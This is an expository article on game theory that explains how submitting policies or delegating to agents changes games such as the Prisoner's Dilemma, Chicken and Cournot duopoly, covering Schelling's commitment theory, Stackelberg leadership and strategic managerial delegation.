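# Commitment and delegation to submitted policies: how acting through programs and learning agents changes a game

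## What changes when players submit policies instead of choosing actions?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what others choose. Its textbook models have each party pick its own move, but people and firms often act through something else, such as a lawyer with instructions, a price-matching clause, a bidding program, or a learning algorithm. The party whose payoff is at stake is the *principal*. Whatever acts for it is the *delegate*, and a *policy* is the rule that determines what the delegate does given what it observes. When principals choose policies and leave the moves to them, choosing a policy becomes a game itself, the *meta-game*, built on the original *base game*.

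The meta-game, in which players submit policies, can end very differently from the base game, in which they choose actions themselves. Principals who would do badly in person sometimes do well through delegates, and sometimes the reverse happens. Delegation alone doesn't cause this difference, because the meta-game reduces to the base game if no one can learn anything about what anyone else has submitted.

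### Games, equilibria and guarantees

A game in its standard form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In *Strategic and extensive games*, Osborne (2005) states the usually implicit assumption that each player commits to an action independently, before knowing what any other player has chosen. An action can be anything, including a single move or a whole contingent plan, so the same definitions also apply to the meta-game.

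Players may also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over actions, in which case they compare expected payoffs. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which every player plays a best response, so no player gains by changing alone. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can randomise.

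An equilibrium under that definition need not be good for the players. One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it leaves no player worse off and at least one better off, and many equilibria have Pareto improvements.

The last concept concerns how badly a player can fare. Suppose the opponent stops caring about its own payoff and adopts whichever strategy, possibly a random one, hurts player *i* the most, while player *i* replies as well as possible. What player *i* then gets is its *minimax payoff*:

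min over the opponent's strategies of (max over *i*'s actions of *i*'s payoff).

An outcome is *individually rational* if every player gets at least their minmax value, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them when they best-respond. Every equilibrium is individually rational because every player in it is best-responding.

### Three base games

The Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story of two suspects deciding whether to confess because he wanted to explain the idea to psychologists. Each player cooperates or defects. The row player's payoff comes first.

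| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, cooperating gives 3 to the other player, and defecting gives 1 to oneself. Defecting yields 1 more whatever the other player does, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, giving each player 2 more. The minimax payoff is 1, because an opponent who wants to do harm defects, and the best reply is to defect as well.

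In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here no action is best regardless of what the other driver does. MathWorld's *Chicken Game* describes two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and a mixed one. With the payoffs above, each driver swerves half the time in the mixed equilibrium, so they crash one time in four. Swerving then earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and going straight earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so neither driver gains by changing. The minimax payoff is again 1, because an opponent trying to minimize a driver's payoff goes straight, and the driver's best reply is to swerve. Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because each driver would like to be the one known to be going straight.

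The Cournot duopoly, named after the economist who proposed the model in 1838, replaces two actions with a continuum. Two firms make the same product and choose quantities q₁ and q₂. The market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂ and each unit costs 1/2 to make, the version that Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, use as their running example. Firm 1's profit is

q₁ × (1 − q₁ − q₂ − 1/2) = q₁ × (1/2 − q₁ − q₂).

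For a given q₂, firm 1's profit is largest at q₁ = (1/2 − q₂)/2, so the more the rival makes, the less a firm wants to make. Firm 2 faces the same formula with the labels swapped, and the only pair that solves both equations is q₁ = q₂ = 1/6. The price is then 2/3, the margin on each unit is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and each firm earns 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

The firms could do better if each produced only 1/8, which would raise the price to 3/4 and earn each firm 1/32. This counts as a Pareto improvement, even though consumers pay more, because consumers are not players in this game. But it is not an equilibrium, since a firm whose rival produces 1/8 does best by producing 3/16, which earns it 9/256, slightly more than 1/32. Each firm's minimax payoff is 0, because if its rival produces 1/2, it cannot make a profit at any quantity.

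### Building the meta-game

Take any of these base games, with payoff functions u₁ and u₂. The meta-game adds a layer in the following steps.

1. Each principal *i* has a set of policies that it may submit. The principals submit π₁ and π₂ at the same time.
2. Each policy receives an observation, o₁ or o₂, which may depend on what the other principal submitted. It could be the other policy's full text, a single number, or nothing.
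3. Each policy turns its observation into an action, a₁ = π₁(o₁) and a₂ = π₂(o₂), or into a probability for each action.
4. The base game pays out. Principal *i*'s payoff from the pair of submissions is Vᵢ(π₁, π₂) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂), in expectation if anything is random.

Submitting policies produces an ordinary game in which the players are the principals, the actions are policies and the payoffs are V₁ and V₂. Nash equilibrium, minimax and other standard concepts apply to it unchanged. Nigel Howard's "metagames" (1971) are a narrower construction because they form a strict hierarchy. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes each level of that hierarchy as a set of conditional commitments defined over the levels below it.

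The payoffs in step 4 belong to the principals. A delegate may have goals of its own, and *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separates these from the principals' goals by defining an "agent game" and a "principal game" with the same actions but different payoffs.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the construction with a divorce. He and she face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire one of two kinds of lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Lawyers know each other's type. Either spouse may also do without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect in person. Filling in the payoffs from the table above gives a four-by-four meta-game:

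| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Cooperate in person | Defect in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate in person** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect in person** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In every column, the flexible lawyer is at least as good for the row player as any other choice, and against a flexible lawyer it is strictly better. Two flexible lawyers therefore form an equilibrium in which both spouses get 3. The payoffs of the underlying dispute are unchanged, but a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer now also causes the other side's lawyer to switch from cooperation to aggression. Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, so the old outcome is still possible.

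### What the meta-game allows

Much of the result depends on the menu of policies. If the menu holds only fixed actions, the meta-game is the same as the base game, which Kalai and colleagues list as the trivial example of their model. Richer menus permit *conditional* commitments, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) illustrates the difference with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a conditional commitment is enough to escape mutual defection and an unconditional one is not. A player who commits to cooperating no matter what invites defection and gets 0, and one who commits to defecting gets 1. To get 3, a player needs something like the flexible lawyer, whose cooperation the other side can lose.

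A menu can also allow combinations of policies that don't determine an outcome. Suppose two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises. Similarly, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to matching the other's action while the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions fits both commitments. If both commit to matching, two outcomes fit and nothing selects between them. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by having each device respond to the other device rather than to the action it takes. An advertisement must then name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might print. The construction above requires every allowed pair of policies to lead to definite actions.

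The game also depends on who can see what. The lawyers cooperate because each knows the other's type, but such information comes in degrees. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each policy receives only a number measuring how different the two policies are. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general device, a "transparency map", which turns one side's program into the belief about it that the other side's program receives. At one extreme the belief identifies the program exactly, and at the other it is the same whatever program was submitted. A principal may also be able to read the other's submission before making its own. Step 1 then no longer holds and the meta-game has a first mover, which matters a great deal in Chicken.

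Finally, it matters whether players can revoke their submissions and whether the other side would notice in time. Kalai and colleagues describe delegation as a commitment when the instruction to the delegate is *irreversible*. Suppose both spouses in the divorce have hired flexible lawyers and expect 3, but can still dismiss them. A spouse who did so at the last moment, too late for the other lawyer to notice, would defect in person and collect 4. The other spouse can anticipate this, so the cooperative equilibrium breaks down. A dismissal that the other lawyer learns of in time does no harm to cooperation, because it triggers the aggressive response that deters defection.

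### Why submission alone changes nothing

The meta-game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the base game if the principals play the base game once, submit their policies simultaneously and cannot take them back, and if no policy or principal receives any information about the other's submission. The menu must also include every constant policy ("always play *x*" for each action *x*). *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* states this result for policies that receive a difference score, and Duclaux and colleagues prove a version for programs and pure strategies.

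Every Nash equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium outcome when principals submit policies, whatever those policies can observe. Suppose each principal submits a constant policy that plays its part in the equilibrium. Constant policies ignore their observations, so a principal who deviates can change only its own action, and in a Nash equilibrium that cannot raise its payoff. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium of every such meta-game on the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with perfect transparency, though better information can add other equilibrium outcomes.

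The other half of the argument depends on policies having no information about what the opponent submitted. If π₁ observes the same y₁ whatever the opponent submits, it can only ever produce π₁(y₁), even if it contains branches for other observations. Now suppose a pair of submissions is an equilibrium of the meta-game but the actions it produces are not an equilibrium of the base game. Then some player would gain by switching to an action *x*, and its principal could have submitted "always play *x*". The other policy would have observed the same thing and acted the same way, so the principal would have gained in the meta-game too, which contradicts the assumption that the submissions were in equilibrium.

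If the lawyers in the divorce cannot tell each other's type, a flexible lawyer cannot adapt to the other and must either cooperate with everybody or be aggressive with everybody. The spouses could already do either without lawyers. In the Cournot game, a firm might tell its delegate to produce 1/4 instead of 1/6, hoping the rival will produce less. But the rival has not seen the instruction and still produces 1/6. The price falls to 7/12 and the margin to 1/12, so the aggressive firm earns 1/48, less than the 1/36 it earned before.

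The result fails when play is repeated, because each round's actions are evidence about the policy behind them. The learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan study respond to one another in this way. The result also fails when the policies can condition on a shared random signal, even though the signal carries no information about anyone's submission. If both policies in Chicken can see the same coin flip, "swerve on heads, go straight on tails" and the reverse form an equilibrium that gives each driver an average payoff of 2.5, with no crashes. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players condition their actions on related random events, and independent choices cannot reproduce it. Osborne gives a similar game in which a partly shared signal raises each player's expected payoff from 14/3, in the mixed equilibrium, to 5. A coin flip doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting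 is better whether it lands heads or tails.

Information about a submitted policy can leak without affecting the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can replace any policy it might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent and plays whatever action the player likes. When both players can do this, the pure equilibrium outcomes are the same as the base game's, whatever else the policies reveal. For example, knowing which firm wrote a program doesn't help the opponent if the firm writes cooperative and uncooperative programs that look alike from outside. Testing has the same weakness. A policy can behave well on every test input and differently on other inputs, so tests don't deter deviations unless the real interaction is indistinguishable from one of the tests. When each program reads the other's exact code, no two programs look alike,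 and outcomes beyond the base game's equilibria become possible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one opaque player is enough to prevent cooperation. The proof by Duclaux and colleagues applies to each player separately, and it shows that a player whose deviations are undetectable must be playing a best response to the other's action, which here means defecting. The other principal, however transparent its own policy, can secure 1 by submitting "always defect", so it also defects rather than cooperate and get 0.

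## Why can binding oneself in advance help, and what makes a threat credible?

In the Cournot game, a secret instruction to produce 1/4 backfired because the rival couldn't react to it. The same instruction pays off if the rival sees it before choosing and knows that it is final. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this case in 1934. In a Stackelberg game, a *leader* commits, and a *follower* observes the commitment and then chooses what is best for itself.

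The leader can work backwards. The follower will answer any q₁ with (1/2 − q₁)/2, so the leader's profit is

q₁ × (1/2 − q₁ − (1/2 − q₁)/2) = q₁ × (1/2 − q₁)/2,

which is largest at q₁ = 1/4. The follower then produces 1/8 and the price is 5/8. With a margin of 1/8 on each unit, the leader earns 1/32 and the follower 1/64. Each earned 1/36 when they chose simultaneously, so the follower is worse off even though it now knows more.

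The leader's best response to the follower's 1/8 is 3/16, not 1/4. The leader would therefore like to cut back once the follower has chosen, and a follower that expected this would choose more than 1/8. So the leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its choice.

In Chicken, if one driver visibly and irrevocably commits to going straight, the other must choose between swerving for 1 and crashing for 0. The other driver swerves, and the committed driver gets 4, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on cases like this. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a commitment as leaving the other party the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. A driver can do this by speeding up until stopping is impossible.

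### Threats, promises and warnings

Going straight regardless is an unconditional commitment, which works like moving first. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, distinguishes this from a threat, which fixes how a player will react to the other's move. The player would rather not carry out the threatened reaction when the time comes. If the player would choose it anyway, Schelling prefers the word "warning", because the player is only informing the other side of incentives that already exist. A promise also binds a player to a reaction it would rather avoid, but the other side wants that reaction.

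Suppose the Cournot follower announces in advance that it will produce 1/2 if the leader produces anything, and 1/4 otherwise. If the follower produces 1/2, the leader loses money at any positive quantity. A leader who believes the announcement therefore produces nothing, and the follower earns the monopoly profit of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, twice what a Stackelberg leader earns. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, since the leader cannot gain by producing and the follower never has to act on the threat. But the leader has no reason to believe the announcement, because if it produced 1/4, the follower would lose 1/8 by carrying out the threat and earn 1/64 by producing 1/8 instead.

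Nash equilibrium allows such threats because it treats each player's whole plan as a single choice, and the parts of a plan that play never reaches don't affect payoffs. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces this way of describing games to John von Neumann, who in 1928 reduced games with many moves to one simultaneous choice of strategies. Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from a point at which everyone knows what has happened so far. Strategies are *subgame perfect* if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the Cournot game, subgame perfection requires the follower to plan a best response to every quantity the leader might choose. This rules out the threat to flood the market, and the leader produces 1/4.

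If a follower can bind itself before the leader moves, the game has an earlier stage in which the follower can change what it will be able or willing to do later. Its threat can then be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Schelling had already explained why a player might want to bind itself to a harmful act: "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end".

If the leader produced 1/4 and the follower carried out this threat instead of accommodating, the follower would lose 9/64 and the leader 6/64. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in *Games and Decisions* that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt its target more than the threatener. Schelling rejected this, and Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also sets out to disprove it. A leader who is sure the follower would flood the market compares only its own payoffs, 0 for staying out and a loss for producing.

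In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first and the other replies, both do better if the second player can make a binding promise. Suppose the second player says that it will defect if the first defects, and cooperate if the first cooperates. The first half is only a warning, because defection is its best reply anyway. The second half is a promise and needs something to back it, because once the first player has cooperated, the second would rather defect and get 4. If the promise is binding, both cooperate and get 3, and if it isn't, both defect and get 1. Schelling gives the starker example of a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner, if the prisoner could find a way to guarantee silence afterwards.

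A promise exists for the recipient's benefit, so the recipient should be able to release the person who made it, but a threat is useless if its target can cancel it. In other respects, threats, promises and unconditional commitments have the same requirements: the other side must learn of the commitment before acting, believe it, and expect it to stay in force. Schelling points out that being out of reach beforehand may deter someone from making a threat, but being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threat already binds its sender.

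Vague terms also weaken commitments. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan declared that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not set base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and Schelling reports that the scheme "suffered from implausibility". If a threat leaves room for judgment, both sides will prefer a lenient reading once deterrence has failed.

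### What does the binding

In Schelling's general account, a player makes a commitment by visibly and irreversibly lowering some of its own payoffs. In Chicken, suppose one driver arranges to incur a penalty *c* for swerving. If the other goes straight, swerving now yields 1 − *c* and going straight yields 0, so the threat to go straight is credible only if *c* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, the other driver swerves, and the committed driver gets 4 and never incurs the penalty. A penalty of 1/2 is too small, because the other driver knows that the first would still swerve to avoid a crash.

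Commitment devices differ in what makes them binding. Most of the examples below are Schelling's, but the airline example is from *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues.

| What binds | Examples | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The other options are gone | A car going too fast to stop; an airline website with a fixed menu of choices | The player has kept another way out |
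| A penalty for backing down | Union negotiators whose members will replace them if they settle for less | The penalty is smaller than the cost of standing firm |
| Reputation | A union that will soon bargain with other employers | Nobody else learns the terms, or no later dealings follow |
| A contract with a third party | A bet that the player loses by conceding | The third party agrees to cancel it |
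| An agent or machine makes the decision | A buyer's representative with a fixed price limit; a time lock on a bank vault | The principal can change the instructions or override the machine |

Schelling's best-known commitment device is a bet. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the house is worth more to the buyer. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to pay $5,000 if the price of the house goes above $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001, more than the house is worth to them. The buyer can show the seller the bet instead of bluffing. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. The bet works only if the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons never to renegotiate.

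Concern for reputation can make a threat credible only if other parties will see whether it is carried out. A union with many negotiations ahead can convincingly say that a concession in one would weaken its position in the others, but an employer with one plant and one union can't make that argument. Dividing a threat into small steps also helps, because carrying out the first few can show that the rest will follow. For example, a donor may not be believed if it threatens to end all foreign aid, but it can be believed if it threatens to cut aid slightly after each misuse of funds.

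Slantchev uses a broader classification that includes reducing one's freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Manipulating risk can work without making disaster certain, since a player may only need to make it more likely. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) formally models penalties for conceding and lets the bargainers' demands determine how strongly each is committed. As these penalties become very large, the model predicts a single division of the gains, known as the Kalai bargaining solution. When two parties commit at once, their commitments may also conflict, as when both drivers in Chicken commit to going straight.

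### When commitment hurts

The mere ability to commit can be a weakness. A voter who could prove how they voted could sell their vote, but others could also force them to vote a certain way. Schelling notes that a compulsory secret ballot protects voters by making such proof impossible.

A player can also lose by committing to the wrong kind of strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. When they choose simultaneously, each does best to randomise evenly, and both average 0. A player who visibly commits to heads loses 1 for certain. But a player who commits to tossing the coin still averages 0, because the opponent learns the odds but not the result.

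Commitment to a mixed strategy can do better than break even. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives this example, with the row player as leader:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up strictly dominates Down, so without commitment the column player expects Up and chooses Left, and the row player gets 1. If the row player commits to Down, the column player chooses Right and the row player gets 2. If the row player instead commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is still slightly better for the column player, and the row player averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Up rises toward one half, the row player's average payoff approaches 2.5.

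The leader could not achieve this by tossing a coin first and then publicly committing to whichever action comes up. The follower would see the result and respond to it, so the leader could never average more than 2. The leader must also remain bound to the lottery after the follower has chosen Right, even though it would then prefer to play Up for certain and get 3. Observing a single action may not be enough to tell whether the leader cheated.

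Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy has equilibrium payoffs at least as high as in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game, when the payoffs are compared as sets. For Nash equilibria, Conitzer explains that the leader can always commit to its own equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well as in that equilibrium. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions do not hold with three or more players.

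Finding the best commitment is also fairly easy. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm described a method in 2006. For each follower action, it finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response. Each search is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In the example, let *p* be the probability of Up. Left is a best response when *p* is at least 1/2, and the leader then earns *p*, which is at most 1. Right is a best response when *p* is at most 1/2, and the leader then earns 2 + *p*, which is at most 2.5. The leader therefore chooses *p* = 1/2 and counts on the follower to choose Right.

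At exactly 1/2, however, the follower is indifferent, and if it chooses Left the leader gets 0.5. This is typical of games where the best commitment is mixed. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that if all the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure, with only one best response for the follower, or mixed, with another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The leader can avoid the tie by giving up a little of its payoff, but at *p* = 0.49 a follower that chooses Left by mistake loses only 0.02, while the leader loses 2. At *p* = 0.4 the leader expects 2.4, and the follower loses 0.2 by the same mistake, so a reasonably careful follower is less likely to make it. This matters in practice because, as Bulinski and colleagues note, security agencies have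 used such models to randomise airport checks and coast guard patrols.

### Schelling on agents

Schelling described two ways an agent can commit its principal. The first is through instructions that are hard to change, provided the other side can see that they are. For example, a company's directors may authorize its representative to pay no more than $16,000 for a house, and then be unable to meet again for months. The second is through the agent's own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

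In Schelling's numerical example of the second case, the column player moves first and the row player replies. The figures in brackets are what a third person, who has had no say so far, would receive from each outcome.

| | I | II |
|---|---|---|
| **i** | 5, 3 (2) | 0, 2 (1) |
| **ii** | 0, 4 (1) | 1, 5 (0) |

If the row player makes the reply, it answers I with i and II with ii. The column player therefore chooses II and gets 5, leaving the row player with 1. Now suppose the row player irreversibly hands its move to the third person, who does better with i whatever the column player has done. The column player now gets 3 from I but only 2 from II, so it chooses I, and the row player gets 5. Even if the row player has to pay the third person's 2 out of its own winnings, it keeps 3.

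The row player gains because the agent has different preferences and would answer II with i, which the row player would never do. The arrangement can still fail if the column player bribes the agent. After choosing II, the column player could offer the agent slightly more than 1 to play ii and keep almost 4, which is better than the 3 it would get from I. Like the house buyer's betting partner, the agent must be someone the other side cannot reach or cannot pay.

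## Why would a principal give a delegate goals that differ from its own?

The row player in Schelling's example gained by handing its move to someone with different preferences. A firm's owners can create such preferences in a manager through pay, so they don't have to find someone who already has them. A manager whose bonus depends on sales will sell more aggressively than the owners would, and a rival who knows about the bonus will expect this. Economists call this use of incentives *strategic delegation*.

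John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985. In 1987, Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, developed it by studying owners who choose their managers' incentives before the managers compete. Both papers conclude that the firms will not behave as profit-maximisers, even though the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model care only about profit.

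### A manager with a sales bonus

Fershtman and Judd's game has two stages. The owners, who are the principals, simultaneously choose contracts. The managers, who are the delegates, see both contracts and then choose how much to produce. Each manager's bonus is proportional to

*w* × profit + (1 − *w*) × revenue,

where the owner chooses the weight *w*. The owner also sets a fixed payment that brings the manager's expected total to what the manager could earn elsewhere. The manager therefore costs the same whatever the weight is, and the owner can choose *w* purely for its effect on the firm's profit.

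Profit is revenue minus cost, so the expression above equals revenue − *w* × cost. A manager with a weight below 1 acts as if production were cheaper than it is. In the Cournot game from the earlier sections, where the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂ and each unit costs 1/2, manager *i* acts as if the unit cost were xᵢ = wᵢ/2. Manager 1 maximises

q₁ × (1 − q₁ − q₂ − x₁),

which gives the best response q₁ = (1 − x₁ − q₂)/2. Manager 2's best response has the same form, and solving the two equations together gives

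q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 and q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

If owner 1 lowers x₁ by 0.03, firm 1 produces 0.02 more and firm 2 produces 0.01 less. The price is (1 + x₁ + x₂)/3. The owner still pays the real cost of 1/2 per unit, so its true profit is

(1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3 × ((1 + x₁ + x₂)/3 − 1/2) = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)/18.

This is largest where 4 − 8x₁ − 2x₂ = 0, so owner 1's best response to x₂ is x₁ = (2 − x₂)/4.

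Suppose owner 2 rewards profit alone, so that x₂ = 1/2. Owner 1 then chooses x₁ = 3/8, which corresponds to a weight of 3/4 on profit. The managers produce 1/4 and 1/8, and the owners earn 1/32 and 1/64, as in the Stackelberg game. The managers choose their quantities simultaneously, but owner 1 gets a leader's profit because manager 2 has seen manager 1's contract and responds to it.

A smaller change shows that the gain comes from manager 2's response. Suppose owner 1 lowers its manager's effective cost from 0.50 to 0.48. If firm 2 kept producing 1/6, owner 1 would lose only about 0.0001, because a small departure from the profit-maximising quantity barely reduces profit. But manager 2 cuts production to 0.16, so owner 1 earns 0.0288, about 0.001 more than the original 1/36.

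Owner 2 has the same opportunity. When both owners respond optimally, x = (2 − x)/4, so x = 2/5 and each puts a weight of 4/5 on profit. Each firm produces 1/5, the price is 3/5 and the margin is 1/10. Each owner earns 1/50, which is 28% less than the 1/36 it would earn if both managers maximised profit.

The principal could also be a government. Fershtman and Judd point to work by James Brander and Barbara Spencer on governments that subsidise exporters. In this example, a subsidy of 1/10 per unit also lowers a firm's effective cost from 1/2 to 2/5. If the firm sells only abroad, its country gains the firm's profit minus the subsidy. That gain is again 1/50 when both governments pay the subsidy.

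### The owners' dilemma

Suppose each owner can choose only between a contract that rewards profit alone and one with a weight of 4/5 on profit. Multiplying the owners' profits by 900 gives whole numbers:

| | Profit only | Sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit only** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Sales bonus** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which offering the sales bonus is defection. Delegation leaves the principals worse off than in the base game, although each chose its contract rationally and could foresee the consequences.

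Consumers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. If the firms have different costs, delegation also moves production towards the lower-cost firm. With unit costs of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, that firm makes about 64% of the output in the ordinary Cournot game and about 73% when both owners delegate.

The owners might try to avoid this outcome by ordering their managers to produce fixed amounts. If owner 2 orders 1/6, its manager can't react to anything, so owner 1 gains nothing from a sales bonus and does best by also producing 1/6. When demand is certain and owners can give such orders, the ordinary Cournot outcome is therefore also an equilibrium, alongside the one where each firm produces 1/5. Fershtman and Judd accept that owners would then be more likely to settle on the Cournot outcome, since both earn more. They defend the sales bonus by arguing that real owners write contracts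 before they know market conditions, and want managers who can adjust. But a manager who can adjust to demand will also adjust to the rival manager's incentives, so each owner again has a reason to offer a sales bonus.

Uncertainty about costs has the opposite effect. Fershtman and Judd find that owners distort their managers' incentives less when the firms' costs vary independently, because a fixed weight on profit suits some realised costs badly. The distortion also depends on the number of firms. With *n* identical firms in the numerical example, the equilibrium weight on profit is 1 − (n − 1)/(n² + 1). A monopolist has no rival to influence, so its weight is 1. The weight is 4/5 for two firms and about 0.91 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the number of firms grows further.

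The dilemma also assumes that the owner alone decides how the manager's bonus works. *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017) shows that the standard prediction that both owners choose sales contracts may fail when owners have to negotiate over their managers' pay.

### Why price competition reverses the result

Quantities in the Cournot game are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other wants to produce less. Decisions are *strategic complements* if an increase by one party makes the other want to increase its own. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced both terms in 1985. Prices are often complements when firms sell similar but not identical products, because a firm that raises its price loses fewer customers if its rival has raised its price too.

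An owner in such a market wants its manager to be less aggressive. In Fershtman and Judd's model of price competition, a firm's sales fall when it raises its own price and rise, by a smaller amount, when its rival does. Suppose firm 1 sells 18 − p₁ + p₂/2 units, firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the labels swapped, and each unit costs 3. A manager with effective cost x₁ sets

p₁ = (18 + x₁ + p₂/2)/2.

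If both managers maximise profit, each firm charges 14, sells 11 units and earns 121. If the owners choose the weights, each puts a weight of 3/2 on profit. A weight above 1 means the manager loses pay for extra revenue at a given profit, so here the manager sets the price as if each unit cost 4.5 instead of 3. Each firm then charges consumers 15, sells 10.5 units and earns its owner 126.

If only one owner delegates this way, it earns about 121.5 and its rival about 125.4. The delegating owner gains, but its rival gains more because it benefits from the higher price without restraining its own manager as much. In the Cournot game, a lone delegating owner gained at its rival's expense. Sklivas likewise finds that delegation moves firms competing on quantity closer to perfect competition, and firms competing on price closer to collusion.

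The difference comes from how the firms compete, not from their products. Fershtman and Judd note that firms with differentiated products would also want aggressive managers if they competed on quantity. The two owners may even want opposite things from their managers. If firm 1 sets a price while firm 2 must commit to a quantity for technical reasons, owner 1 will reward overproduction to make firm 2 cut back, while owner 2 may reward restraint so that firm 1 keeps its price high. In each case, the owner chooses its manager's incentives based on how the other manager will respond.

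### Contracts that make cooperation possible

The losses in the Cournot game depend on restricting delegates' goals to linear combinations of profit and revenue. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that if the contracts are common knowledge, every *Pareto-optimal* outcome of the base game (one with no Pareto improvement) can be the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. But this can't be true of outcomes that aren't individually rational, such as the Pareto-optimal outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player gets 4 and the other 0.

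*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) describes the contracts behind the theorem as "target" schemes. The delegate's pay rises with the principal's payoff up to a target, then stays constant. The target is the payoff the principal receives when the principals' joint payoff is maximized. In the Cournot game, the two firms can earn at most 1/16 together, so an equal split gives each a target of 1/32. Each manager's bonus would then rise with the firm's profit up to 1/32 and stay constant above it.

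If both firms produce 1/8, both managers have reached their targets. A manager could raise the firm's profit to 9/256 by increasing production to 3/16, but would not be paid more for it, so neither manager has a reason to deviate.

The owners must also have no reason to change the contracts. Suppose owner 1 offers its manager a more aggressive contract, and manager 2 sees it. If manager 2 can still reach the target, firm 2 earns at least 1/32, which leaves firm 1 at most 1/32 because the joint maximum is 1/16. If manager 2 can't reach the target, the bonus still rises with profit, so manager 2 maximises profit. Owner 1 is then in the position of a Stackelberg leader, who also earns at most 1/32. Under the target contract, a manager gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative rival but still responds to an aggressive one.

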